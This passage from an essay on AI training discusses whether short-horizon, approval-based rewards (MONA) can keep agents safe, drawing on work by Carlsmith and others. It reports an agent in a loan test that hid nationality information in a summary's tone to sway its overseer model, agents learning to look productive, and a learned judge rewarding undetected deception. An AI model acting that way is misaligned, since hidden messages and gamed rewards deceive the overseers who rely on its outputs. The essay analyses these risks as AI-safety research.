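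Basing approval on better forecasts of the results did not solve the problem in the loan test. The researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and used the copy's decision to score the summary. The agent went back to hiding nationality in the tone, because the tone swayed the copy too. They warn that a prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders who noticed the hidden information would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why.

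Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks, found that researchers commonly add rewards for individual steps. These step rewards don't make training myopic if later rewards still count towards earlier steps, as they did under ordinary training in the loan test. Chen and colleagues also warn that the signals used to train and evaluate agents may rest on the same assumptions about progress. An agent that learned to look productive could then score well in both training and evaluation.

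### How much short-range models could do

Carlsmith thinks models with short-range goals could do much of the research most relevant to AI safety, such as writing papers under frequent supervision, running short experiments, looking for bugs and testing security. He expects the period when this work matters most to be worryingly short anyway.

Carlsmith's argument extends to some projects that people couldn't complete alone. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. A model that optimizes only for immediate approval suggests one step at a time. If the person can recognize good steps, the model gets the most approval by suggesting steps that lead to the billion dollars. When the person judges badly, Carlsmith expects plans that look good but fail, rather than plans designed to take power.

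On this view, a developer who cares about safety could keep episodes short for research and security work and use approval for the rest. Carlsmith doesn't expect developers in general to show this restraint. He lists several ways the approach could fail. Some necessary tasks may be too hard for people to check, developers may be unable to control how far ahead a model's goals reach, and someone could easily turn a powerful short-range model into a long-range one. Training directly for distant results may also work better.

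He adds that ordinary safety training already concerns outcomes beyond the episode. For example, a developer wants a model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb would not go off for ten years. Developers may therefore want their models to care about some long-term outcomes even when training them on short conversations.

In 2022, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that long-range planning gives AI only a limited advantage over people who use short-range AI tools. Their claim is most plausible where distant results depend heavily on chance. Chance also makes those results a poor training signal, because a developer needs many more attempts to tell a good early decision from a lucky one. If they are right, developers will concentrate on better short-range tools and leave strategy to people, and a company that pays for month-long training will gain little over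 its rivals.

However, a company might prefer an AI planner that is only as good as a person, because it costs less and can supervise thousands of agents through the night. The comparison with people using short-range tools leaves out the cost of the people.

### The competitive case for long outcome rewards

Companies want results such as next year's profit, and a model trained on real results could learn strategies that no overseer would have approved in advance. Developers who use MONA give up this kind of improvement. They lose more as models overtake their overseers, so they would face the most pressure to abandon step approval when their models were most capable.

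Current models are also weakest where feedback is slow. Rewarding them for results measured months later might improve their judgment, since those results contain information that overseers don't have. If nothing else improves it, developers will lengthen episodes despite the long waits between updates, starting with work where better decisions are very valuable.

Many errors of judgment can be caught without waiting for long-term outcomes, though. When GPT-6 Astra mistook failed runs in its own experiment for a finding, a careful reviewer could have caught the mistake the same day. Training with better reviewers would help with errors like this. Rewards based on long-term outcomes have a clearer advantage for decisions such as which research programme to start or which product to build, where even experts often disagree until they see the results.

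Developers could also learn from the outcomes of long projects without running long training episodes. Companies that use agents already collect records of what the agents did and how the projects turned out. A developer could train a judge on these records to predict a project's success from an early step, then use the judge's predictions to reward a new model immediately. This would avoid most of the wait for projects to finish.

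This combination looks more commercially attractive than either strict step approval or month-long episodes, at least for work that produces plenty of records. It also resembles the prediction market that the DeepMind researchers warned about. A judge trained on profits could learn that misleading customers raises them, and reward a model for the first step of a deception that no person had noticed. Hour-long episodes would then teach the model to pursue results months away.
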